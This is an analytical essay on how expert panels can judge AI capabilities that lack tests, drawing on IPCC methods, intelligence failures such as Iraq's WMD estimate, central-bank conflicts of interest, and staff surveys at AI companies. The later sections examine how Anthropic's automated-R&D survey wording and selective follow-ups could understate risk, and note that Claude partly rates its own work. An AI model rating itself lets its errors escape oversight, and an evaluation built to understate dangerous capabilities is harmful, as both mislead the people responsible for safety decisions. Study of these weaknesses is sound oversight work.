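An AI panel should therefore replace "high agreement" with the number of members who agree and the number of independent trials behind their answers, in this case "34 of 40 members, one trial". It should also publish the members' probabilities and label them low confidence, as the IPCC did with its wider sea-level range. If it withheld probabilities until confidence was high, it would have little to publish about capabilities that lack tests.

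### Slow reports and quick polls

The IPCC plans to release the final report of its current cycle by late 2029. According to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025), governments had still not agreed on a timeline two years into the process. An AI assessment on that schedule would mostly describe systems that people had stopped using. Even a yearly report can be badly out of date long before the next one comes out.

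A monthly poll can respond to a new model within weeks, but it gives readers much less to check. A Chicago-style panellist supplies a vote, a confidence rating and perhaps a sentence of comment. If the panel is wrong, readers cannot tell whether its members relied on a bad trial, misread a good one or had a different task in mind. The IPCC's traceable accounts are meant to make such errors easier to find, although *Confident, likely, or both* notes criticism that authors have applied the uncertainty language inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are still unclear.

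A panel could combine a monthly poll with a slower review of the reasoning behind the answers. If it tracked 24 statements, two or three members could write a page each month on two of them, listing the evidence, how far it applies and what would change their minds. Each statement would then be reviewed about once a year, and the other members would only need to answer the poll. Organisers could review a statement early if its average moved sharply, to find out whether members had new evidence or had merely followed one another.

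## Intelligence estimates of hidden capabilities

Intelligence analysts often have to judge what a foreign government can do now without being able to see it. This is the closest precedent for experts who rate an AI capability that nobody has tested. Analysts have a good record of forecasting events, but much less is known about their accuracy on hidden capabilities. Two of their most important capability estimates, of Soviet missiles around 1960 and Iraqi weapons in 2002, were badly wrong.

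### How well analysts forecast events

The best data come from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast one of nine probabilities ranging from 0/10 to 10/10, and a manager reviewed it. The finished reports omitted these numbers. One forecast, for example, gave a 1/10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

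Two experts from outside the analysts' division divided the forecasts between them and recorded the outcomes. As a check, both coded the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them.

The analysts put 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for someone who knew only how often the events happened overall. Their discrimination was therefore very good. Their calibration was also good, as their stated probabilities typically differed from how often events happened by 13 percentage points.

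Most of that gap came from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes cut the typical gap to about 5 points by changing every 75% forecast to 90%, every 25% forecast to 10%, and the other values similarly. They chose this correction using the same forecasts, so it would probably work less well on new ones. The analysts were most underconfident on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers.

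The study left out about 16% of the forecasts because they used words such as "could" instead of a number, and about 20% of the rest because the experts couldn't say clearly whether the event had happened. These omissions probably don't explain the good results. When Mandel and Barnes counted every forecast without a number as 50%, the Brier score rose only to 0.097.

A more serious concern is that the questions may have been easy. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) points out that 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead and that more than half had almost perfect scores. The experts also rated the difficulty of the questions after the events, when a surprising outcome can seem to have been obvious.

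*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts and again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence. The most prominent forecasts in the reports were as accurate as the rest, so the analysts hadn't done well merely by adding easy ones. But the researchers could score only 2,013 of the forecasts, largely because the others were worded too vaguely.

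None of this shows that analysts can judge hidden capabilities. About a quarter of the 3,881 judgements that Mandel and Barnes collected were explanations, such as the probable cause of a current event. These are closer to what a capability panel does, but the study didn't score them. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) expected people to make finer distinctions about the present than about the future, but had no data to test this.

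### A disputed comparison with a prediction market

American intelligence agencies have also run an internal prediction market, in which staff bet points on future events. Researchers compared the market's forecasts on 99 questions with those in intelligence reports. The reports contained no suitable numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. The market's Brier score was 0.188, compared with 0.252 for the reports (lower scores are more accurate).

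Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that the comparison may have measured the readers' own views more than the reports. The five readers had made their own forecasts before opening the reports, and these scored 0.194, about as well as the market. Their estimates of what the reports implied also correlated strongly with their own forecasts, though some correlation is unavoidable because both concern the same events. The original researchers replied that readers' own views had only a modest influence, and that they had meant to measure the reports as readers understood them.

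The dispute leaves open which method forecasts better, but it shows how unclear forecasts in words can be. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the probabilities they inferred from the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American agencies tried to work out how many long-range missiles the Soviets had and would soon have. They had little direct evidence. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the flights over it ended when the Soviets shot down a plane in May 1960. Analysts also used signals from missile tests, estimates of what Soviet factories could produce, and boasts by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

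In early 1960, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 missiles ready to launch by mid-1961. In June 1961, their main estimate was 50 to 100 launchers. Air Force intelligence thought there were more, while the Army and Navy thought there were far fewer. After satellite photographs covered much more of the Soviet Union, the agencies cut the estimate in September to between 10 and 25, when the true number was about four.

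The agencies had relied too heavily on what the Soviets were able to build. The first Soviet long-range missile was huge and hard to keep ready for launch, so the Soviets built very few and waited for better designs. Agencies that worked separately could all make this mistake, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Dissent was not a reliable guide either. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth than the main estimate, but the Air Force was further from it, so readers couldn't have told from the disagreement alone which agency to believe.

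### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In September 2002, during the debate over going to war with Iraq, members of Congress asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies. The agencies finished it in October. It was their first such estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, part of a Senate committee's report.

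The table compares the US Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002) with what American-led search teams found after the invasion, as reported in the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005). The president set up the commission to find out why the agencies had been wrong.

| Judgement | Confidence | Dissent in the key judgements | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical weapons | High | None | No substantial stockpiles |
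| Iraq has biological weapons | High | None | No evidence of stockpiles |
| Iraq is likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | State Department | No evidence of attempts to restart the programme after 1991 |
| Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN's range limit | High | None | Correct |

The nuclear judgement relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to this, although the department still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

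The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy experts' view of the tubes and thought they were probably for rockets. It said the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq had a coordinated nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was closer to the truth than the majority, but even it believed Iraq was making at least a limited effort. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons.

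These dissents gave careful readers useful warnings about the tubes and the drones. But the key judgements recorded no disagreement about whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, because all the agencies wrongly believed it did.

### Shared sources and assumptions

Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission found that CIA analysts relied on him too much because his stories fitted what they already believed. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that James Pavitt, a senior CIA official, told the commission he hadn't known that Curveball was the main source for the biological weapons assessments.

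The commission found a similar problem in the president's daily intelligence briefings. Frequent reports on the same topic made it seem that new evidence kept confirming the old, even when all the reports came from one source. The agencies also had no general rule for recalling reports from discredited sources. As a result, information from another known fabricator ended up in the estimate and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations.

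The agencies also all assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons. The suspicion was reasonable, since Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors, and the agencies had badly underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. But over time they began to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons. They even expressed high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of its programmes. Once analysts treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment, a search that finds nothing can't change their minds.

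This affected how analysts reasoned about the tubes. Iraq said they were for rockets, and analysts dismissed this as a cover story. Iraq would probably have said so whether or not it was true, so its statement was weak evidence. But the tubes also had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. That would be a strange coincidence if the tubes were for centrifuges, so analysts should have given it much more weight.

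The commission blamed the agencies for weak reasoning and for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. It didn't blame them for suspecting Iraq, because only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt weapons work. It found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission's mandate was deliberately limited to examining the agencies, so nobody could rule out that pressure from the White House had caused the problem.

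The agencies may also have overcorrected for their earlier failure to detect Iraq's nuclear programme. Tetlock and Mellers warn that after a public failure, agencies can easily learn only to avoid their last mistake. An AI panel that has just underestimated a new model could also overcorrect and believe impressive claims too readily.

### Probability words and confidence levels

In 1951, American intelligence officials called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate and later led the office that produced such estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had in mind a 65% chance, which surprised the official, who had assumed it was much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind,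 and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table of phrases with numerical meanings. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6. Some colleagues thought this gave language a false precision, and Kent gave up trying to get everyone to adopt the table.

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey of 240 analysts, found that they agreed on the meaning of some words much more than others. For "probably", 90% gave a meaning within 10 percentage points of the most common answer, compared with 55% for "believe" and 49% for "serious possibility". The Iraq estimate often used similar phrases, such as "we judge" and "we assess", which gave readers little idea of the odds.

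The current American rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. They define seven probability ranges. "Likely", for example, means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Friedman and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by using such ranges. They rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts to the middle of the range each fell in. Average Brier scores became 0.7% worse, though the best forecasters' scores became 6.1% worse. Rounding to three levels made average scores 11.8% worse.

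Those calculations assume that readers know the ranges. Mandel and Irwin (2021) found in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that accuracy suffered substantially when readers relied on their own interpretations of the words. Defining terms can therefore help readers understand an estimate, but these studies don't show that it improves the analyst's judgement.

The American rules also separate likelihood from confidence, as the IPCC's do. Analysts must not state both in the same sentence, because readers had confused them. A 2019 National Intelligence University paper found that the confusion continued. Agencies used different criteria for confidence, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Despite years of revised guidance, nobody had shown that the levels accurately convey uncertainty.

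The rules may also have had limited influence on everyday work. A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the official probability scale. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that organisers should check whether panellists follow the definitions they receive.

### Recorded dissents and competing teams

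The American rules also require analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies, but a public version of an estimate can leave these out. The public version of the Iraq estimate, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), began by stating as fact that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes. The classified version introduced this claim with "we judge" and referred to the State Department's dissent. An AI panel's press release could easily leave out the same information by reporting only the majority's answer.

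Publishing dissents shows readers that a question is open, but it doesn't necessarily make the main estimate more accurate. To find out whether dissents deserve more weight, researchers would need to compare their accuracy with that of majority views across many estimates, including little-known ones.

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let teams of outside experts use the agency's secret evidence to write rival assessments of Soviet forces. The best-known team, led by the historian Richard Pipes, argued that CIA analysts had underestimated Soviet ambitions because they assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

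This was a reasonable challenge, but several of the team's own claims greatly overstated Soviet capabilities. The team suggested that the Soviets might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as they turned out to have. It also suggested that the lack of evidence for a new Soviet submarine-detection system could mean that the Soviets had deployed one secretly, the same kind of reasoning that later failed in Iraq.

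The CIA later concluded that its own estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces, so the team had pushed in the wrong direction on that question. One exercise can't show that competing teams generally make estimates worse, but this one had no team to argue that the CIA's estimates were too high. If an AI panel uses competing teams, it should have one argue that a capability is weaker than most members think and another that it is stronger.

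### How far the comparison applies to AI

The comparison with AI is closest for models that a company has built but not released. Outsiders must judge these from hints by staff, selected results, earlier models and the company's computing power. Someone who assumes that a company with enough chips must already have a given model repeats the mistake of the missile gap. If ten panellists have all heard about the same unpublished result, their estimates may seem to confirm each other, as the reports based on Curveball did.

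Even a careful outside investigation, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, may not solve this problem. METR is far more credible than Curveball, but an expert who repeats METR's conclusion without seeing the redacted evidence still provides no independent confirmation.

The comparison is much weaker for released models, because panellists can test them. If one panellist says a public model can handle supply negotiations, another can try it on 50 contracts. American analysts couldn't inspect Iraq's facilities this way. Trials won't reveal everything a model can do, since a better harness may improve its results considerably, but they make false claims easier to expose.

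Governments also hide weapons more deliberately than companies hide products. Saddam Hussein's government, for example, had a powerful security service and a long history of deceiving inspectors. Companies protect trade secrets, but they usually want customers to know what their products can do. Experts judging AI should therefore have better evidence than analysts judging a hidden arsenal, although some of that evidence will come from advertising.

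The missile gap and the Iraq estimate are also famous because they were wrong, so they illustrate how experts can fail together but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Organisers can still take precautions against the same errors. They should ask about released and unreleased models separately, and for an unreleased model, ask members where their evidence originally came from and what they would expect to see if the model lacked the capability. If a source turns out to be wrong, organisers should tell everyone who relied on it and ask them to answer again. When the company releases the model, organisers can test it and score the earlier answers.

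## Conflicts of interest and the value of inside knowledge

Someone asked for an impartial judgement has a conflict of interest if they could gain or lose by the answer. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company has one when a panel asks about the company's newest model, even if the engineer's answer is accurate. Bias is a systematic error in the answers, and people can be biased without gaining from it. A panellist who once wrote that AI would never negotiate well has a prior commitment, which makes it embarrassing to change their mind. Secrecy is a separate problem, because an honest and unbiased employee may still be forbidden to say what they know.

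Organisers can find out about panellists' shareholdings and past articles by asking. They can detect bias only by comparing panellists' answers with measured results, which seldom exist for capabilities that have no tests.

### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

People inside AI companies often use new models before anyone else and see results that their employers never publish. What they learn can greatly change an estimate of AI's capabilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared two kinds of estimate of the longest task AI can complete 80% of the time. One kind extrapolated from METR's benchmark of timed tasks, and the other used OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performed in their own work. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Staff may give agents some tasks that nobody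 could complete, which would explain part of the gap. Still, a panellist who knew only the benchmark would probably have rated AI much too highly on the companies' own work.

The same insiders have shares and careers at stake, and they also have confidentiality duties. Those duties alone kept many industry scientists out of the OECD's trials. Outsiders can speak more freely, but they know less.

Insiders may gain from a high rating in some situations and a low one in others. When a company launches a product, its staff gain if people think the product is capable. But when the company is deciding whether a model needs stricter safeguards, a high rating can mean delay and expense, so the same staff may gain from a low one.

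Outsiders have interests too. A safety organisation may find it easier to raise money if AI looks dangerous, and a commentator known for calling AI overrated has a reputation to protect. An accountant who rates AI's bookkeeping may be competing with it for work. A panel that asks its members only about ties to AI companies will miss these interests.

### Central banks judging their own policy

Economics has some of the best measurements of how experts' findings vary with their employer. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought large amounts of bonds and other assets to support their economies, a policy called quantitative easing. Their own economists then wrote many of the studies of whether it worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková et al., 2021) compared central bankers' findings with those of academics across 54 studies of the policy's effects in the United States, the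 United Kingdom and the euro area.

The last column of the table shows how much larger the estimates were when all of a paper's authors worked at central banks than when none did, after adjusting for the country studied and the number and experience of the authors.

| Estimated peak effect | Average of all studies | Central-bank difference |
|---|---|---|
| On output, whole programme | 1.57% | 0.72 points |
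| On prices, whole programme | 1.42% | 1.28 points |
| On output, per 1% of GDP spent | 0.24% | 0.15 points |
| On prices, per 1% of GDP spent | 0.19% | 0.20 points |

All of the central-bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers. Central bankers also used more positive adjectives in their summaries.

Career incentives may be part of the reason. Central bankers who reported larger effects on output had better careers afterwards. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with about half a promotion, such as moving halfway from economist to senior economist. Researchers at Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders opposed the policy, found smaller effects on output than academics did, although this evidence is statistically weak. Fabo and colleagues also surveyed heads of research at 24 central banks. Management always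 reviewed papers before release at 38% of the banks, and often did at another 21%.

But people who believe in economic intervention may be more likely to work at a central bank. Fabo and colleagues also found no evidence that central bankers were more favourable to their own bank's programme than to other banks' programmes, as they might have been out of loyalty to their employer. The test was weak, because few papers covered more than one economy. Academics aren't a neutral baseline either. They need striking results to get published, and Fabo and colleagues cite research by Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein showing that academic economists don't always disclose their private financial ties.

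In 2022 Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek showed that some of the differences lost statistical significance when they gave extreme estimates less weight. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) replied that most of those estimates came from influential central-bank papers in respected journals, so there was no reason to discount them. Weale had sat on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates, and he and Wieladek had published their own estimate of the policy's effects, so they had a stake in the argument. But anyone can rerun the calculations with and without the extreme estimates, so readers don't have to trust either side. A panel's judgments about untested capabilities are much harder to check this way, so its members' interests matter more.

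Nobody knows the true effect of quantitative easing, so the study can't show which group's estimates were closer to it. Central bankers may have understood the policy better. An AI panel would have the same problem. Suppose 30 outsiders put the probability that an AI system has some capability at 40% on average, and ten company employees put it at 80%. The panel's organizers couldn't tell from the gap alone whether the employees had seen a successful trial or were too fond of their own product.

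Organisers could learn a little more by asking about released models from several companies. If staff at two companies each rate their own model above the other's, while outsiders who have used both see no difference, inside information is a less likely explanation. Staff might still be better at using the model they know, so organisers should give everyone the same examples of each model's work to rate.

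### How the IPCC handles conflicts

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC and criticised it for having no conflict-of-interest policy. The IPCC adopted one in 2011. It defines a conflict as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Before the IPCC appoints authors, they must disclose interests such as jobs, consulting work, investments and research money from companies, as well as significant non-financial interests, which can include a seat on the board of an advocacy group. The rules therefore cover people who might gain from exaggerating climate change as well as those who might gain from playing it down.

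Under the IPCC's conflict of interest policy, a strong opinion is not a conflict if the person doesn't stand to gain from it. The IPCC deals with strong opinions by choosing author teams with a balance of views. This seems right for an AI panel too, because excluding everyone with a known view on AI would rule out most of the people who have thought about it.

The IPCC normally bars people from serving as authors if they have a conflict of interest that can't be resolved. It can make an exception if the person would make a unique contribution and it can keep the conflict from harming the report, but it must publish its reasons. On an AI panel, this exception could apply to almost anyone who works on a leading company's unreleased models, because hardly anyone else has used them. How the panel handled these members' answers would then matter more than its rule about who may join.

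### Anthropic's surveys of its own researchers

AI companies already use staff opinion to judge a capability that lacks a good test. They publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 included an "internal model use survey". One purpose of these surveys is to find out whether a model could replace a junior researcher, since such a model might greatly speed up AI development.

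For Claude Opus 4.5, later that year, the survey used a numerical rule. The model stayed below Anthropic's threshold if most of the staff surveyed thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job, and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Critics pointed out that a model could pass even if a quarter of the staff thought it could do the job. It would be unwise to treat the risk as ruled out when that many of the people who know the model best think it can. Among the heavy users surveyed, the median estimate was a doubling of productivity, and the average was more than a tripling. Such estimates are hard to trust after METR's trial, in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards.

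The survey became more important with Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the model had outgrown most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

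Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that none of the 16 people believed the model met the threshold. But five had at first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. More accurately, 15 people thought the chance was below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no usable answer.

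Anthropic had good reason to follow up, because people do misread survey questions, as the OECD's experts showed. But it followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk, which can make the count too low. Suppose five of 16 employees think a model meets the threshold and 11 don't, and two people in each group tick the wrong box by mistake. The survey still counts five people who think it does, the correct number. If the company then checks only those five answers, it finds two mistakes and reduces the count to three. Checking all 16 would also have found the two people who wrongly ticked "unlikely" and kept the count at five.

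METR had only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it thought employees might find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey.

METR had more serious objections to the survey itself. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 1% chance and someone who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box, a range far too wide for ruling out a dangerous capability. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the next safety level, and employees read in the opening line that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The main question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards a low rating. METR also doubted that employees who had spent little time using the model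 could judge how much better it would perform with improved tools.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The employees were therefore probably right about the model, but readers couldn't have known this from the survey.

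METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and either an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted to know how long each respondent had used the model. METR expected Anthropic to respond to the criticism by correcting its statement about the employee who hadn't answered directly, and METR dropped two objections from an updated version of its review. Anthropic had written that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous". If a later survey splits evenly, a company that has relied on near-unanimity will need another rule for deciding, and it would be better to write that rule before seeing the answers.

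### How OpenAI estimates what its agents complete

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks, which could easily be mistaken for staff opinion. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the company's November report. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

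OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company had measured success until then. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long each would take a person. The November estimate probably used a similar method, in which case researchers didn't vote on whether the agents had succeeded.

The researchers' judgement still affects the figure, because they choose which tasks to delegate. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the rise could come from researchers learning which tasks agents are good at. That knowledge would be useful to OpenAI, but it wouldn't mean the agents had improved.

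The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks to agents, 60 of the tasks have a clear outcome, and the agents succeed at 30 of those. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the rate for all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The uncertain tasks probably include much of the open-ended work that a panel on untested capabilities would want to know about.

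OpenAI kept researchers' views on AI separate from these outcome measures in its November report. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to leading agents. A question about a trade-off is harder to answer with vague enthusiasm than a request for a rating, although this trade-off was hypothetical. In interviews, staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". This criticism of the company's own product suggests that at least some employees felt free to speak, but OpenAI chose which comments to report.

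Classifying outcomes automatically removes the influence of an individual employee's shares or career, but the company still chooses the classifier and the definitions. In 2025 OpenAI publicly set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the announcement, because the definition allows for human direction. But OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result, and a few independent experts with access to the same records could have made the announcement much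 more convincing.

By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI points out that the index relies partly on ratings by Claude. If Claude misses a type of error when it does the work, it may well miss the same error when it rates the work.

### Excluding insiders

Q16, a public benefit corporation, recruited volunteers in 2026 for a new panel to assess AI capabilities each quarter. Panellists may not work for any of the laboratories they assess. Q16 argued that the public shouldn't depend on the heads of AI companies to learn how close superintelligence is, since they have an obvious conflict of interest. Panellists spend a few hours each quarter answering specific questions about what has changed. Q16 combines their answers into a number between 0 and 1, which represents the panel's overall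 probability judgement about how close AI is to a defined threshold.

Q16 planned a practice round for September and its first full round for October. It doesn't appear to have published a result by early December, so nobody can yet judge how well the panel works.

The exclusion rule is simple and makes the panel look independent, but as stated it covers only employment. A former employee with a large shareholding could join, as could an academic whose research depends on a company's money or an activist whose organisation raises funds by warning about AI. Q16 could close most of these gaps by asking for a list of interests.

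The rule's main drawback is that volunteers outside the laboratories will know little about unreleased models except what companies announce. They can test released models, but for unreleased ones they may end up relying on the statements that Q16 wanted to avoid. Q16 also plans to publish only the median and spread of its members' scores, so readers won't be able to check whether panellists with different interests answered differently.

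A panel could keep employees from voting and still use their knowledge by treating them as witnesses. An employee might report that an agent had processed 4,000 invoices and that staff had corrected 300 of them, and the independent members would decide what this implied. A specific count is easier to check or later disprove than a rating of 80%. The employees could still leave out unflattering facts, so the panel should ask every company the same questions and publish which ones each company declined to answer.

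### Disclosure and separate results

Disclosing conflicts of interest loses less information than excluding the people who have them. Members list their employers, investments, funding and relevant public commitments, and readers decide how much weight to give their answers. Some people will refuse to publish their finances, but a panel can ask only for broad information, such as whether a member owns shares in an AI company.

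Readers who know about a conflict of interest still don't know how much to discount an answer. Anyone reading a central bank's paper on quantitative easing could see where its authors worked, but only a comparison of 54 studies showed how much the findings differed. Readers of a single AI poll might ignore a disclosed interest, or dismiss a well-informed answer because of it.

Reporting the two groups' results separately helps more. In the earlier example, with 30 outsiders at 40% and ten employees at 80%, the combined average is 50%, which describes neither group. Reporting both averages shows readers the gap and what excluding the employees would do. It also lets organisers compare the groups' accuracy once a test exists. If the employees are more accurate on released models from other companies as well as their own, their answers deserve more weight.

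Even on an anonymous panel, readers may be able to identify the members of a small group. Combining staff from several companies would protect them, but the answers of members with opposite interests might then cancel out. For a question about one company's model, it would be better to separate the answers of the company's own staff from those of its rivals' staff, even if this means waiting until several rounds can be combined.

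### Confidential access for independent members

A company can also let outsiders see its private evidence, as Anthropic did when METR assessed it in autumn 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

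The access revealed information that the public couldn't have known. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may well have been accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

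This affected how outsiders could read the company's safety claims. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

However, confidential access can limit what reviewers publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it said it had redacted METR's report extensively because the information could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and Naam's criticism that the redactions were irresponsible doesn't address it, but readers can't check whether every redaction served that purpose. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. In the earlier review of the February report,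 Anthropic even had the power to veto publication, but it removed nothing.

An evaluator that wants to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's published disagreements suggest that this hasn't silenced it, but a panel shouldn't depend on one organisation's willingness to criticise the company that invites it. The panel, rather than the company, could choose two or three members with different views and interests to have access, and replace them each year.

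Those members could record their probabilities before and after seeing the private evidence. If all three moved from about 40% to about 70% on the same statement, readers would learn, without seeing the evidence, how strongly it had affected people with no stake in the company. If the company objected that the numbers alone would help its competitors, the panel could delay publication by a few months, which would protect the secret but leave the public with older estimates.

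## Comparing a panel's readings over time

A panel's rating of an AI capability can rise from 50% in January to 60% in June because AI has improved. It can also rise because different people answered, or because members learned from taking part, lowered their standard for "can do", or came to understand the question differently. Panel drift is a change in the rating that comes from the panel's members or their standards rather than from AI.

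### How an average can move when AI hasn't

Suppose a panel has 30 academics, who put a capability at 40% on average, and 10 industry experts, who put it at 80%. The panel's average is (30 × 40 + 10 × 80) / 40 = 50%. By the next round, ten academics have left, and the organisers have replaced them with industry experts who also average 80%. With 20 people in each group, the panel's average is 60%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the organisers had given each group half the weight from the start, they would have reported 60% both times. Equal weights aren't necessarily right, but they don't change when people leave.

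A panel's readings can also change because its members learn. Todd, who sits on an AI forecasting panel, attributes forecasts that proved too low to two mistakes, including not appreciating that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A panellist who learns this will give higher forecasts next time, even if AI has not improved in between. This makes the panel more accurate, but people reading its chart could mistake the higher forecasts for a sign of progress in AI.

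Members' standards can fall as well as rise. People who correct AI's mistakes every day, for example, may stop counting the corrections as failures.

A question's meaning can shift even when its wording stays the same. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), panel members estimated the probability that AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Members who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful speed-up of human work as substantial assistance, while those who gave low ones required much more. If everyone adopted the broad reading after a famous case, the average would rise even if members' expectations of AI had not changed.

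### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

That question came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the largest panel of AI experts now running. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025. According to Murphy and colleagues, 339 experts completed at least one of the panel's first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. For comparison, the institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. LEAP runs a new survey, or wave, of five or six questions roughly every month.

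To keep changes in membership from shifting its results, LEAP gives the four expert groups equal weight and adjusts for characteristics such as age, experience and employer. In the first wave, 8% of the experts who answered worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those the institute had set out to represent. The adjustment raised their share to 16%. Each laboratory employee therefore counts about twice, so a few of them can change the result.

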